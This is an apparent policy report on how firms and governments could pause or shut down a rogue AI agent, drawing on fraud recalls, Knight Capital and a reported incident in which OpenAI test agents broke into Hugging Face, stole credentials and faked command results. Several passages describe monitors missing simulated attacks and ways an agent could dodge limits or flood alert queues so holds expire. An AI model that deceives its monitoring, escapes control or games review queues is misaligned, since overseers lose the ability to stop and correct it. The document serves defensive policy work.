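The named contact can make a large difference. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes home buyers who sent $449,000 to a criminal posing as their attorneys. The real attorneys tried to reach the receiving bank, without success. When the FBI's team asked for a freeze, the bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

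In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. Its success rate has been falling:

| Year | Losses in the team's cases | Frozen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $462 million | $380 million | 82% |
| 2022 | $591 million | $433 million | 73% |
| 2023 | $758 million | $538 million | 71% |
| 2025 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |

The 2020 figures come from the FBI's *2020 IC3 Report*, and the 2022 figures come from the FBI's *IC3 Recovery Asset Team*. The last two rows cover only transfers within the United States. In 2025, the team froze about 52% of the money in transfers abroad.

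The decline may be related to a change in the type of crime. The team used to deal mostly with criminals who tricked a business into making a transfer. In 2025 it saw more cases where criminals took over a victim's account, which can involve 50 or more simultaneous payments to accounts at several banks. Each receiving bank has to freeze its share of the money. Responders would face the same problem with a rogue agent that had divided its money among ten accounts.

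Officials agree that speed matters but give different deadlines. FinCEN (2026) says it is most likely to recover money when someone reports the transfer within 72 hours. The head of the FBI's Salt Lake City office told KSL NewsRadio that 48 hours was ideal. *U.S. Attorney's Office and FBI Phoenix Highlight Email Scams and Preventive Measures* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona) recommends 24 hours. These deadlines are probably rules of thumb, since the money becomes hard to recover once the criminal moves it on, which might take an hour or a week. The FBI's team now also tries to freeze money at the next bank if it knows where the money went.

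The 58% figure describes selected cases. In 2025 the complaint center received about a million complaints reporting $20.9 billion in losses, and the team froze about 3% of that amount. The process originally covered only international transfers of at least $50,000 made in the previous 72 hours, according to *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), a notice from ALTA, a trade body for title insurers. The team now handles domestic transfers too. KSL NewsRadio reports that it deals mainly with bank transfers, but more than half of the losses reported in 2025 involved cryptocurrency.

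A recall also needs a victim who notices the loss. If an agent pays for servers with money it earned, nobody will ask for the money back. The process is more useful as a model of how one firm's alert can protect another. In March 2025 the team got a bank to freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from a fraud victim in Missouri. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank contacted the city's bank, which recalled the money. If cloud providers and banks shared a record of the accounts they had suspended, one firm's suspension could alert the others to a rogue agent in the same way, as long as the agent reused an account.

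### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A recall comes too late if a system can do its damage in minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how faulty software lost a broker more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The broker, Knight Capital, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. It settled without admitting or denying most of the order's findings.

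In late July, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth, which still had old, defective code on it. At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error that referred to the old code. They sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, so someone who understood the first one would have had 89 minutes to prevent the loss. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

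When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, so the 45 minutes were mostly response time. Technicians looked for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

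Staff should have disconnected first, because each minute of delay cost $10 million. Disconnecting would have interrupted honest customers' business, and staff probably expected to find the fault within a few minutes. Waiting would have been reasonable if a minute's delay had cost little. Responders who try to repair a system with a rogue agent in it could also make things worse, since they would be changing the system before they understood what the agent was doing.

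An automatic limit could have stopped Knight's trading almost immediately. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second. Staff monitored positions with a tool that raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of another trading group's strategies.

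American rules had required brokers to have such controls since 2011. Brokers' systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under these rules.

Exchanges also have limits that pause trading automatically. Trading in a single share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, all trading normally stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. These market-wide halts would probably not have stopped Knight, because it was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts, which put little downward pressure on the index. Limits work best when they are close to the system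 that might fail and can measure what that system is doing.

A cloud provider could set a similar limit on how many servers a new account may rent before a person has reviewed it. The provider wouldn't need to know what a rogue agent looks like to apply the limit. But unlike Knight's software, an agent that knew the limit could deliberately evade it by staying just below it on many accounts.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

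After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted a rule of pausing activity before fully investigating it. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring software flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They may also end the experiment straight away.

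This rule would probably have made a difference on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. Even if staff had received it half an hour later and then used their full 30 minutes, they would have paused the test by 13:03, 1 hour and 40 minutes before agents stole the passwords and keys. They actually began stopping it at 17:37. They would also have needed a way to pause everything at once, and OpenAI did not fully block new runs of the test until the next day. It is now developing a tool that can halt tests by type of agent or task.

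It is harder to say what would have happened on 27 June, when staff may have taken the scanning for a normal part of a hacking test. They could have called the alert a false positive within minutes and let the test continue. An alert triggered by real scanning isn't a false positive in the ordinary sense, so the rule would be stronger if staff had to establish that somebody had authorised the activity.

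Thirty minutes is also too long for the fastest kinds of harm. If Knight's losses grew steadily, it lost about $307 million in the first half hour. If an agent can copy itself to another company's servers in a few minutes, an institution would have to pause it immediately and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to lift the pause.

For now, the activity continues if nobody answers the page, so the rule is weaker than a true default hold. OpenAI is working on software to end a test automatically when staff don't respond within a short time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The article also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. If the authorisation had to be renewed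 regularly, letting it lapse would stop an agent even after its operator had lost control. But existing versions of the technology would need better protection against tampering, and countries with access to such chips would have to cooperate.

There is still little evidence of how OpenAI's rule works in practice. Neither OpenAI's report nor the Axios article says how many alerts have led to a pause, how many were false or how long staff took to respond. The company plans automated tests of its security controls. These could include staged alerts at 3 a.m. on a Sunday to measure how quickly someone pauses the activity.

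The rule also cannot respond to behaviour that the monitors miss. Anthropic, another AI developer, tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts at catching each. According to Axios, the monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results may not match what would happen with a real agent, but any rule that begins with an alert would have failed to respond to the half that the monitoring never caught.

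### When a pause is worth its cost

Staff can turn the rule for acting on a probably false alert into a threshold. If p is the probability that an activity will cause harm, A the loss that a pause would avert and C the cost of pausing, then pausing is worthwhile when

p > C / A.

If a pause costs $100,000 and would prevent a $50 million loss, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of that loss exceeds 0.2%. Staff would therefore have to be more than 99.8% sure that the activity was harmless before letting it continue. OpenAI's requirement for conclusive evidence that an alarm is false comes close to this standard, and it means staff don't have to estimate tiny probabilities under pressure.

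A is the loss that the pause prevents, which can be much smaller than the total harm. If a pause stops the agent only half the time, it prevents $25 million in losses on average, and the threshold doubles to 0.4%. If the agent already has copies running elsewhere, pausing one copy may prevent almost no loss, and even an alert that is certain to be correct might not justify an expensive pause.

The cost depends on how long the pause lasts. If a full day costs $100,000, an hour costs about $4,200, which lowers the threshold for pausing to about 1 in 12,000. The lower threshold applies only if staff can learn enough in that hour to stop the harm. A firm could therefore pause a suspicious activity for an hour on weak evidence and require stronger evidence to extend the pause.

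Pausing can itself be dangerous. When Ireland's health service switched off its systems, hospitals had to cancel appointments. If an AI system controls medical equipment or part of a power grid, a pause can injure people, so the operator needs a safe fallback before it can pause the system by default.

### False stops

At the threshold in the example, 499 of every 500 pauses are false alarms. A firm that pauses something once a week will wait almost ten years on average for a pause that prevents a disaster. Long before then, a manager will probably ask why the firm keeps spending $100,000 a week for no visible benefit. Pausing would still be justified by the expected losses it prevents, but it would be hard to defend after hundreds of false alarms. Before the attack on Target, its security staff had turned off automatic malware deletion, a feature that might have stopped it.

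A strict hold also creates a queue of people waiting for release. A team that can review 100 cases a day but receives 120 will have 600 customers stuck after a month. The team will be under pressure to approve cases without looking at them, and if it does, the hold will delay activity without any investigation taking place.

The best reply is to make each pause narrower, as the Law Commission did when it recommended holding only the suspicious money. Axios describes a product from the software company Salesforce that can stop a single request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. An analyst with an uncertain alert could block one server order and leave the customer's website running. A smaller C lowers the threshold in the formula, so weaker evidence is enough to justify a pause. Fewer people also have a reason to demand an end to the rule.

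Firms should also judge a pause by what staff knew when they ordered it. Pausing an activity with a 1% chance of causing a $50 million loss is a good decision, even though it will look wrong 99 times out of 100.

### Commercial pressure

The firm that pays for a pause often isn't the one that would suffer the harm. In the example, suppose that only $5 million of the $50 million loss would fall on the firm and the rest on other companies. The firm's threshold for pausing would then be 2% instead of 0.2%. When the chance of the loss is between those figures, pausing is best for society but bad for the firm's expected profits. Knight was unusual in bearing most of the cost of its own mistake, and its staff still did not disconnect in time.

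Competition could widen the gap. A day's pause in testing wastes computing time and could also let a rival release a model first, so managers may look for reasons to classify an alert as false. A written deadline makes this harder, because someone has to sign the decision to continue. An automatic stop makes it harder still, although managers can change the software's settings.

Under the British procedure, a bank that pays out suspicious money without consent risks prosecution, so it has a strong reason to wait even if the customer is profitable. The drawback, as in Takáts's model, is that the threat of punishment leads banks to report too much. A law on AI agents could avoid some of this over-reporting by punishing firms for ignoring serious alerts but not for honest misjudgements.

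### Alarms that someone sets off on purpose

An agent that can open accounts cheaply could also undermine a pause rule by using some of them to set off false alarms and keep responders busy. Suppose a team reviews 100 alerts a day in order of arrival, and an agent adds 1,000 in one morning. An alert that arrives just afterwards waits about ten days. The British hold can run out after nine days, so the agent's own payment could go through before anyone had read the request about it.

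Competitors, pranksters and criminals could also trigger false alarms to harm a firm. If each pause cost $100,000, ten false alarms a day would cost the firm $1 million. The firm would soon raise the threshold for a pause or switch the rule off, and a rogue agent might trigger false alarms for that purpose.

An agent might flood a firm's review queue with false alarms so that the hold on its own payment expires before anyone investigates. This danger is hypothetical, and each false alarm would use up one of the agent's accounts and leave a record that might connect it to the others. A firm can treat a sudden burst of alarms as a warning sign and temporarily hold all new accounts while established customers continue as normal. It can also stop holds from expiring whenever the wait for review is longer than the hold period. Honest new customers would then wait longer, but an agent could not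 free its own payment this way.

A pause that affects a whole company or service is harder to protect, because a single false alarm can do so much damage. Requiring a second, independent signal would make such a pause harder to trigger on purpose, but it would also delay the pause when it is needed. The firm could therefore pause the individual agent on the first signal and wait for the second before stopping everything else.

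## Who could order a rogue agent stopped: companies, intermediaries and governments

A firm can pause only what happens on its own systems, and the agent in the four-step example uses several firms' systems in five days. Its bank sees the money, its cloud provider sees the servers, and if it runs on a commercial AI model, the model's developer sees its requests. Each could stop part of the activity. Governments can act against more of it but usually hear about it later.

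Most new laws on AI incidents require companies to report them, but a duty to report doesn't give anyone the power to stop an agent. The office that receives a report about a rogue agent may have no authority to switch it off, while a cloud provider that is able to do so may not have to tell anyone about the incident.

### The developer

While an agent runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can see nearly everything it does and end the run within minutes. An agent that a customer runs through the developer's paid service is almost as easy to stop, because its requests to the model pass through the developer's servers. If the developer cancels the customer's access, the agent has to find another model. If the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, or on a stolen copy, the developer can do little more than tell others what to look for.

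Companies' published policies are clearer about who may release a model than about who may stop one outside working hours. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of staff advises the company's leaders, who decide, and the board can reverse their decision. That process works for a release planned over several weeks, but not for an alert at 5 a.m. on a Sunday. OpenAI's 30-minute rule fills part of this gap. Other developers may have similar gaps, since Somani and colleagues found that the industry's safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk. They recommend written escalation protocols and regular exercises to test them.

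California now requires large developers to publish such a framework. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company responds to critical safety incidents. It doesn't specify who must be able to stop a model, or how quickly. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the California State Assembly said the bill did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required that ability.

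### The business running the agent

Suppose a travel company uses an agent to book hotels, and the agent starts renting servers. The company knows it never asked for servers, so it can tell within a minute that the rental is unauthorized, while an analyst at the cloud provider might need hours to work that out. It can also cancel the agent's passwords, payment cards and access to the model. But it may not notice anything until the bill arrives, and if the agent does the work of a whole department, managers will be reluctant to switch it off.

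The company can make an agent easier to stop later by limiting its access from the start. Stix and colleagues recommend that businesses restrict an agent's permissions to the minimum its task requires, and ask whether it needs each tool. An agent with one card and a low spending limit leaves fewer accounts to close. This doesn't help once the agent has opened accounts under invented names, because the company has no passwords for those and may not know they exist.

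The EU's AI Act will require businesses to suspend their use of a high-risk AI system, and to inform its provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty covers only the uses that the act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, so it probably wouldn't apply to a hotel-booking agent. The EU has postponed the duty until at least December 2027.

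### Cloud and payment companies

Cloud and payment companies' contracts already let them act quickly. Amazon Web Services' customer agreement has long allowed it to suspend an account immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon or anyone else, or could be fraudulent. Google Cloud's terms normally give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage policy, but allow immediate suspension to protect the service or other customers. PayPal's user agreement lets it hold a customer's money for up to 180 days in some cases. None of these companies would have to prove that the customer was an AI system, because a false identity is sufficient reason to act.

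These terms allow a provider to suspend a customer but don't require it to. A provider that keeps serving a suspicious customer usually breaks no AI law and continues to earn revenue from that customer.

The American reporting laws don't cover intermediaries either. California's applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A cloud provider that found somebody else's agent on its servers could report it through California's public form. But the state's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, so it would not have to read a warning from the firm with the best view of the escaped agent.

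### Victims, police and cyber agencies

The victim of an attack often can't identify the attacker. It can block the agent from its own systems, as Hugging Face did, and cancel stolen passwords. It generally can't legally break into the computer that the attack comes from, because American and British laws make unauthorised access a crime even in self-defence. To stop the agent, the victim has to identify the company hosting it and persuade that company to act. A European victim may also have to report a leak of personal data within 72 hours, but this duty exists to protect the people whose data leaked.

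Police can force a company to act if they get a court order. In 2021 a court also let the FBI itself delete malicious software from hundreds of hacked computers across the United States without asking the owners first. This is an encouraging precedent for removing many copies of an agent at once. But the permission came more than five weeks after Microsoft disclosed the attacks, and an American warrant does not cover a server in another country.

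Cyber agencies can be faster, but they have less authority over private firms. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a system, but it mostly advises everyone else. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also mainly gives advice and help. That can be enough when the victim wants help, as Ireland's Department of Health did in 2021.

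It is also unclear whom to call. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an American developer loses control of an AI system and its worried employees do not know which official to contact. The paper proposes a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, a dedicated federal unit, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibilities between agencies. A hotline would shorten the response only if the person answering could reach someone with the power to stop the agent.

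### What AI laws require companies to report

California's law, in effect since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions but sets a shorter deadline. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer ordinarily has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by investigating until it is certain. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and then negotiated changes to it, according to a law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier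 AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, sets fixed deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day category includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to somewhere outside its developer's control.

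The events at OpenAI show how much these differences could matter. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July 2026, after discovering that agents had taken over Artifactory. The break-in at Hugging Face began early on 11 July. The table assumes that OpenAI had to report the 5 July discovery and used all the time each rule allows.

| Rule | Deadline | Report due in 2026 | Time relative to the break-in |
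|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 6 July | More than four days before |
| EU code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 7 July | More than three days before |
| New York, ordinary incident | 72 hours | 8 July | More than two days before |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 10 July | About nine hours before |
| California, ordinary incident | 15 days | 20 July | Nine days after |

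New York's law was not yet in force, and the other laws may not have applied. California's law recognizes only four kinds of critical safety incident, and the takeover caused none of the harm that three of them require. Two require a death or an injury, and the third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls or monitoring. METR found that agents had faked the results of commands, so it might have applied in July. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer judges this first, so a company could honestly conclude that it had nothing to report.

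A narrow definition spares the office a flood of trivial reports like the one American banks produce. But it also excludes near misses, such as the agents' internet access in May, that might reveal a problem early. Both states could ask for short, confidential notes about lesser incidents and keep formal reports for the worst ones.

Even a prompt report might not have protected Hugging Face. Neither state's law sets a deadline for reading a report. California's office may forward reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or state agencies, and New York's may forward its reports to other government bodies. The reporting sections of both laws contain no provision for warning a company that the agent might attack next. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences reports to California's office will have.

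### Models that only their developer uses

OpenAI had never released the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. California's law still applies to such models, because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use, and large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's amended act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same duties.

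The European duty may not apply, because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, it begins when a company places a model on the market. Some of the agents ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, so the company might have owed a report about that model. But if an unreleased model carried out a break-in alone, Europe's AI Office could have nothing to enforce, even if the victim were European.

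This is a serious gap, because developers tend to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. An agent that can reach the internet during a test could hurt the public before it is sold, so the usual reason for regulating products at the point of sale, that unsold products can't hurt the public, doesn't apply.

### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

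The European Commission has the clearest power over an AI model of any regulator discussed here. Since August 2026, it has been able to require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. California's and New York's offices can collect reports and pass them on, and companies that break the state laws face penalties, but neither office can order a developer to shut a model down.

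The Commission's power is still poorly suited to an emergency that unfolds in hours. It was designed for regulating products, and the Commission may first evaluate the model and hold talks with the provider. Withdrawing a model from sale also doesn't stop a copy already running on rented servers under a false name. The power would be more useful after an incident, if a company wanted to keep selling a model whose agents had repeatedly escaped.

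The table summarises each responder's position. The speeds are rough estimates for a responder that already understands the alert.

| Responder | What it sees | What it can stop | How fast | Must it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own runs and requests to its hosted models | Those runs, and customers' access | Minutes | Must report some serious incidents |
| Business running the agent | Its instructions, bills and accounts | Accounts in its own name | Minutes, if someone is on duty | Rarely, though an EU duty to suspend some systems is due |
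| Cloud or payment company | The accounts it hosts | Those accounts | Minutes to a day | May suspend, but seldom has to |
| Victim | The attack on its systems | Access to its systems | Minutes to days | May have to report leaked data |
| Police | What others tell them | Servers and money in their own country, with a court order | Days to weeks | No fixed deadline |
| Cyber agency | What others tell it | In the US, civilian federal systems | Hours to days | Mostly advises |
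| AI regulator | Developers' reports | In the EU, a model's sale; in California and New York, nothing directly | Weeks or longer | State offices must review developers' reports |

The companies in the first three rows can act within minutes, but the law seldom requires them to stop anything. The authorities must rely on others for information and act more slowly. A government could narrow this gap without having its own kill switch. It could require a cloud provider to suspend an account within an hour of a credible warning from a developer, and protect the provider from lawsuits if the warning proved wrong.

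### Emergency powers in the United States, Britain and China

If an agent spread beyond a few accounts, a government might want to shut down data centres or parts of the network. In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 might allow this, since it lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers disagree about how far this power covers the internet, and an agent with no country behind it might not count as a threat of war.

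*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 24 American experts in early 2025. The experts saw little chance of comprehensive federal measures within five to ten years, and they ranked mandatory audits and government restrictions among the least promising of 11 options. They preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. The survey came before the Hugging Face break-in, which may have changed some of their minds.

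Britain has broad emergency powers but no law aimed at rogue agents. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, which may include the disruption of a communications system. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The UK AI Security Institute can test models but can't order a company to stop one. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill.

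China has gone furthest in putting AI into its emergency plans. Zhang and colleagues report that its national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and describe what companies should do before, during and after an incident. China's Cybersecurity Law also lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communications in a region during a major security incident.

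The Chinese government could therefore probably order a shutdown with less legal argument than the other two, but it wouldn't necessarily notice a rogue agent sooner. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for AI emergencies underdeveloped and find that its existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems.

If an agent rents servers in two countries, both governments need to respond. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could save days if one government needed the other's help to find a server. It would be less useful if officials feared that a warning would reveal a weakness, or suspected that the "rogue" agent was a foreign operation. The official who received the warning would also need someone in their own country with the power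 to act on it.

### Four rehearsals of a rogue-AI crisis

That kind of suspicion dominated exercises that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario with different participants. Each run lasted two hours and simulated a meeting of the National Security Council's senior members, with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. The players had to recommend a response to the president.

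In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking control of factories, for unknown reasons.

The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A country can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first half of the game could have ruined the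 best response in the second.

Some players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Taking such steps before an investigation ends is sensible, just as a cloud provider can close an account for a false identity without first proving that an AI system was behind it.

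The shutdown itself was harder, and players in all four runs doubted that the government could switch off the affected systems on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also expected to need information and cooperation from the companies that owned the networks, including foreign manufacturers. Their ideas for attacking the agents directly ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

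Players disagreed most sharply about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to help by destroying machines that could be dangerous, while others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The two groups that discussed public messaging reached no agreement on this. Players in two runs also worried about how shutdown switches in thousands of products would affect security and civil rights, and some suggested making the switches physical so that a compromised system could not override them.

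### What the exercises can show

Role-play is good at revealing what people lack. Officials can write "isolate affected systems" in a plan, but a player who has to recommend it quickly asks which systems, who owns them and how to reach the owners. All four groups ran into this problem, so it is unlikely to be just one group's confusion. They also all wanted a way to talk to China about rogue agents to have been in place before the crisis.

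The exercises are much weaker evidence of how a real government would behave. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. In the third run, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts. Nobody risked a career or a war by making a bad recommendation. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, so any differences in how the groups responded may not be due to who was in them.

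The scenario also left out the hardest parts of handling a warning. The crisis began with 26 deaths, so players didn't have to pick one real alert out of thousands. After a fictional week, the facilitators told them that AI agents were responsible, rather than leaving them to find out. That delay was plausible, since OpenAI took nine days to discover its own part in the Hugging Face break-in.

RAND describes inviting officials, its own analysts and outside experts from universities and think tanks, but it doesn't mention anyone from a cloud provider or AI developer. Those companies would have to carry out most of the shutdowns that the players recommended, so an exercise that tested response time would need to include them. It could start with an unannounced alert about one suspicious account on a Saturday night, mix in false alarms, and record how long each call and decision took.

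### Plans for ordering a shutdown

The players wanted a detailed response plan before a crisis, and researchers have begun to propose such plans. Stix and colleagues call for emergency plans that cover a wide range of events and are easy to put into effect. They divide losses of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, and a "strict" one is permanent and could mean human extinction. The Hugging Face break-in was probably a deviation, so a plan that covered only the two worse degrees would have given nobody a role in July, when stopping the agent was still easy.

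Gruetzemacher matches the response to the severity of the incident more precisely. The lowest of three classes covers measures up to shutting down a single data centre. The middle class includes closing whole cloud regions or parts of the network. The highest involves shutting down power or industrial production across large areas, which could threaten billions of people's food, water and medical care. When an AI system deliberately resists control, each escalation needs approval from a higher level of authority, and officials keep a measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

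This arrangement follows from the threshold for pausing, p > C/A. A junior employee can reasonably suspend one account on weak evidence. If disconnecting a country's networks would cost $10 billion and avert a loss of $1 trillion, it would be justified only if the chance of that loss exceeded 1%. A few suspicious accounts wouldn't establish even that low a probability. The decision should also belong to someone who answers to the public.

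Gruetzemacher's suggested trigger is harder to defend. It would allow a more drastic class of measures once the incident had done more damage than, roughly, the measures would cause. Officials who waited for visible damage could miss the time when closing a few data centres would still stop an agent that copies itself. The paper describes a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system has escaped but does not yet have backup copies. The trigger should therefore depend on the harm officials expect to prevent, even though that is much harder to estimate than the harm already done.

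Asking for approval at each level also takes time. If an alert had to pass through four levels and each took six hours, approval would take a full day. The agent in the four-step example has only a day and a half of work left at its last check. A plan could avoid most of this delay by letting each level act immediately for a limited period while it waits for approval from above. For example, a duty manager might close part of a data centre for six hours, and it would then reopen unless an executive extended the order.

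### When emergency powers go wrong

A plan that is easy to carry out is also easy to misuse. A government could call a rival's AI system, or software that protesters use to organise, a rogue agent and order it shut down. Officials may believe their own claim, since experts have not agreed on what counts as a loss of control. A partial safeguard would be to make shutdown orders expire quickly unless the legislature approves them, as Britain's emergency regulations do. But even a short shutdown can do lasting harm in the week of an election.

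A hostile state might also trick an enemy into disconnecting its own networks by faking the signs of a rogue agent. Gruetzemacher proposes that automatic circuit-breakers should disconnect the system if someone tampers with them. This is the right default for a cluster of computers running AI tests, where a false alarm does little harm. In a power grid, the same default would let an attacker cause a blackout by damaging the breaker. Gruetzemacher accepts that false alarms make automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures.

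It makes an exception for extreme cases, and suggests that infrastructure staff may need a protocol for shutting down by default if they can't reach anyone in charge. Such a protocol could help if a rogue agent cut communications first. Players in one of RAND's exercises had the same worry and wanted a separate, secure way to communicate. But a storm or an ordinary cyberattack can also cut communications, and shutting down infrastructure then would turn a limited disruption into a catastrophe. Backup communications would reduce the need for such a dangerous default.

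Making shutdowns less harmful would help with both kinds of mistake. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if food, medicine and power supplies can survive it. A shutdown ordered on a false alarm would also do less damage. Hospitals and food distributors could use the same preparations after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so money spent on them would not be wasted if no rogue agent ever appeared.
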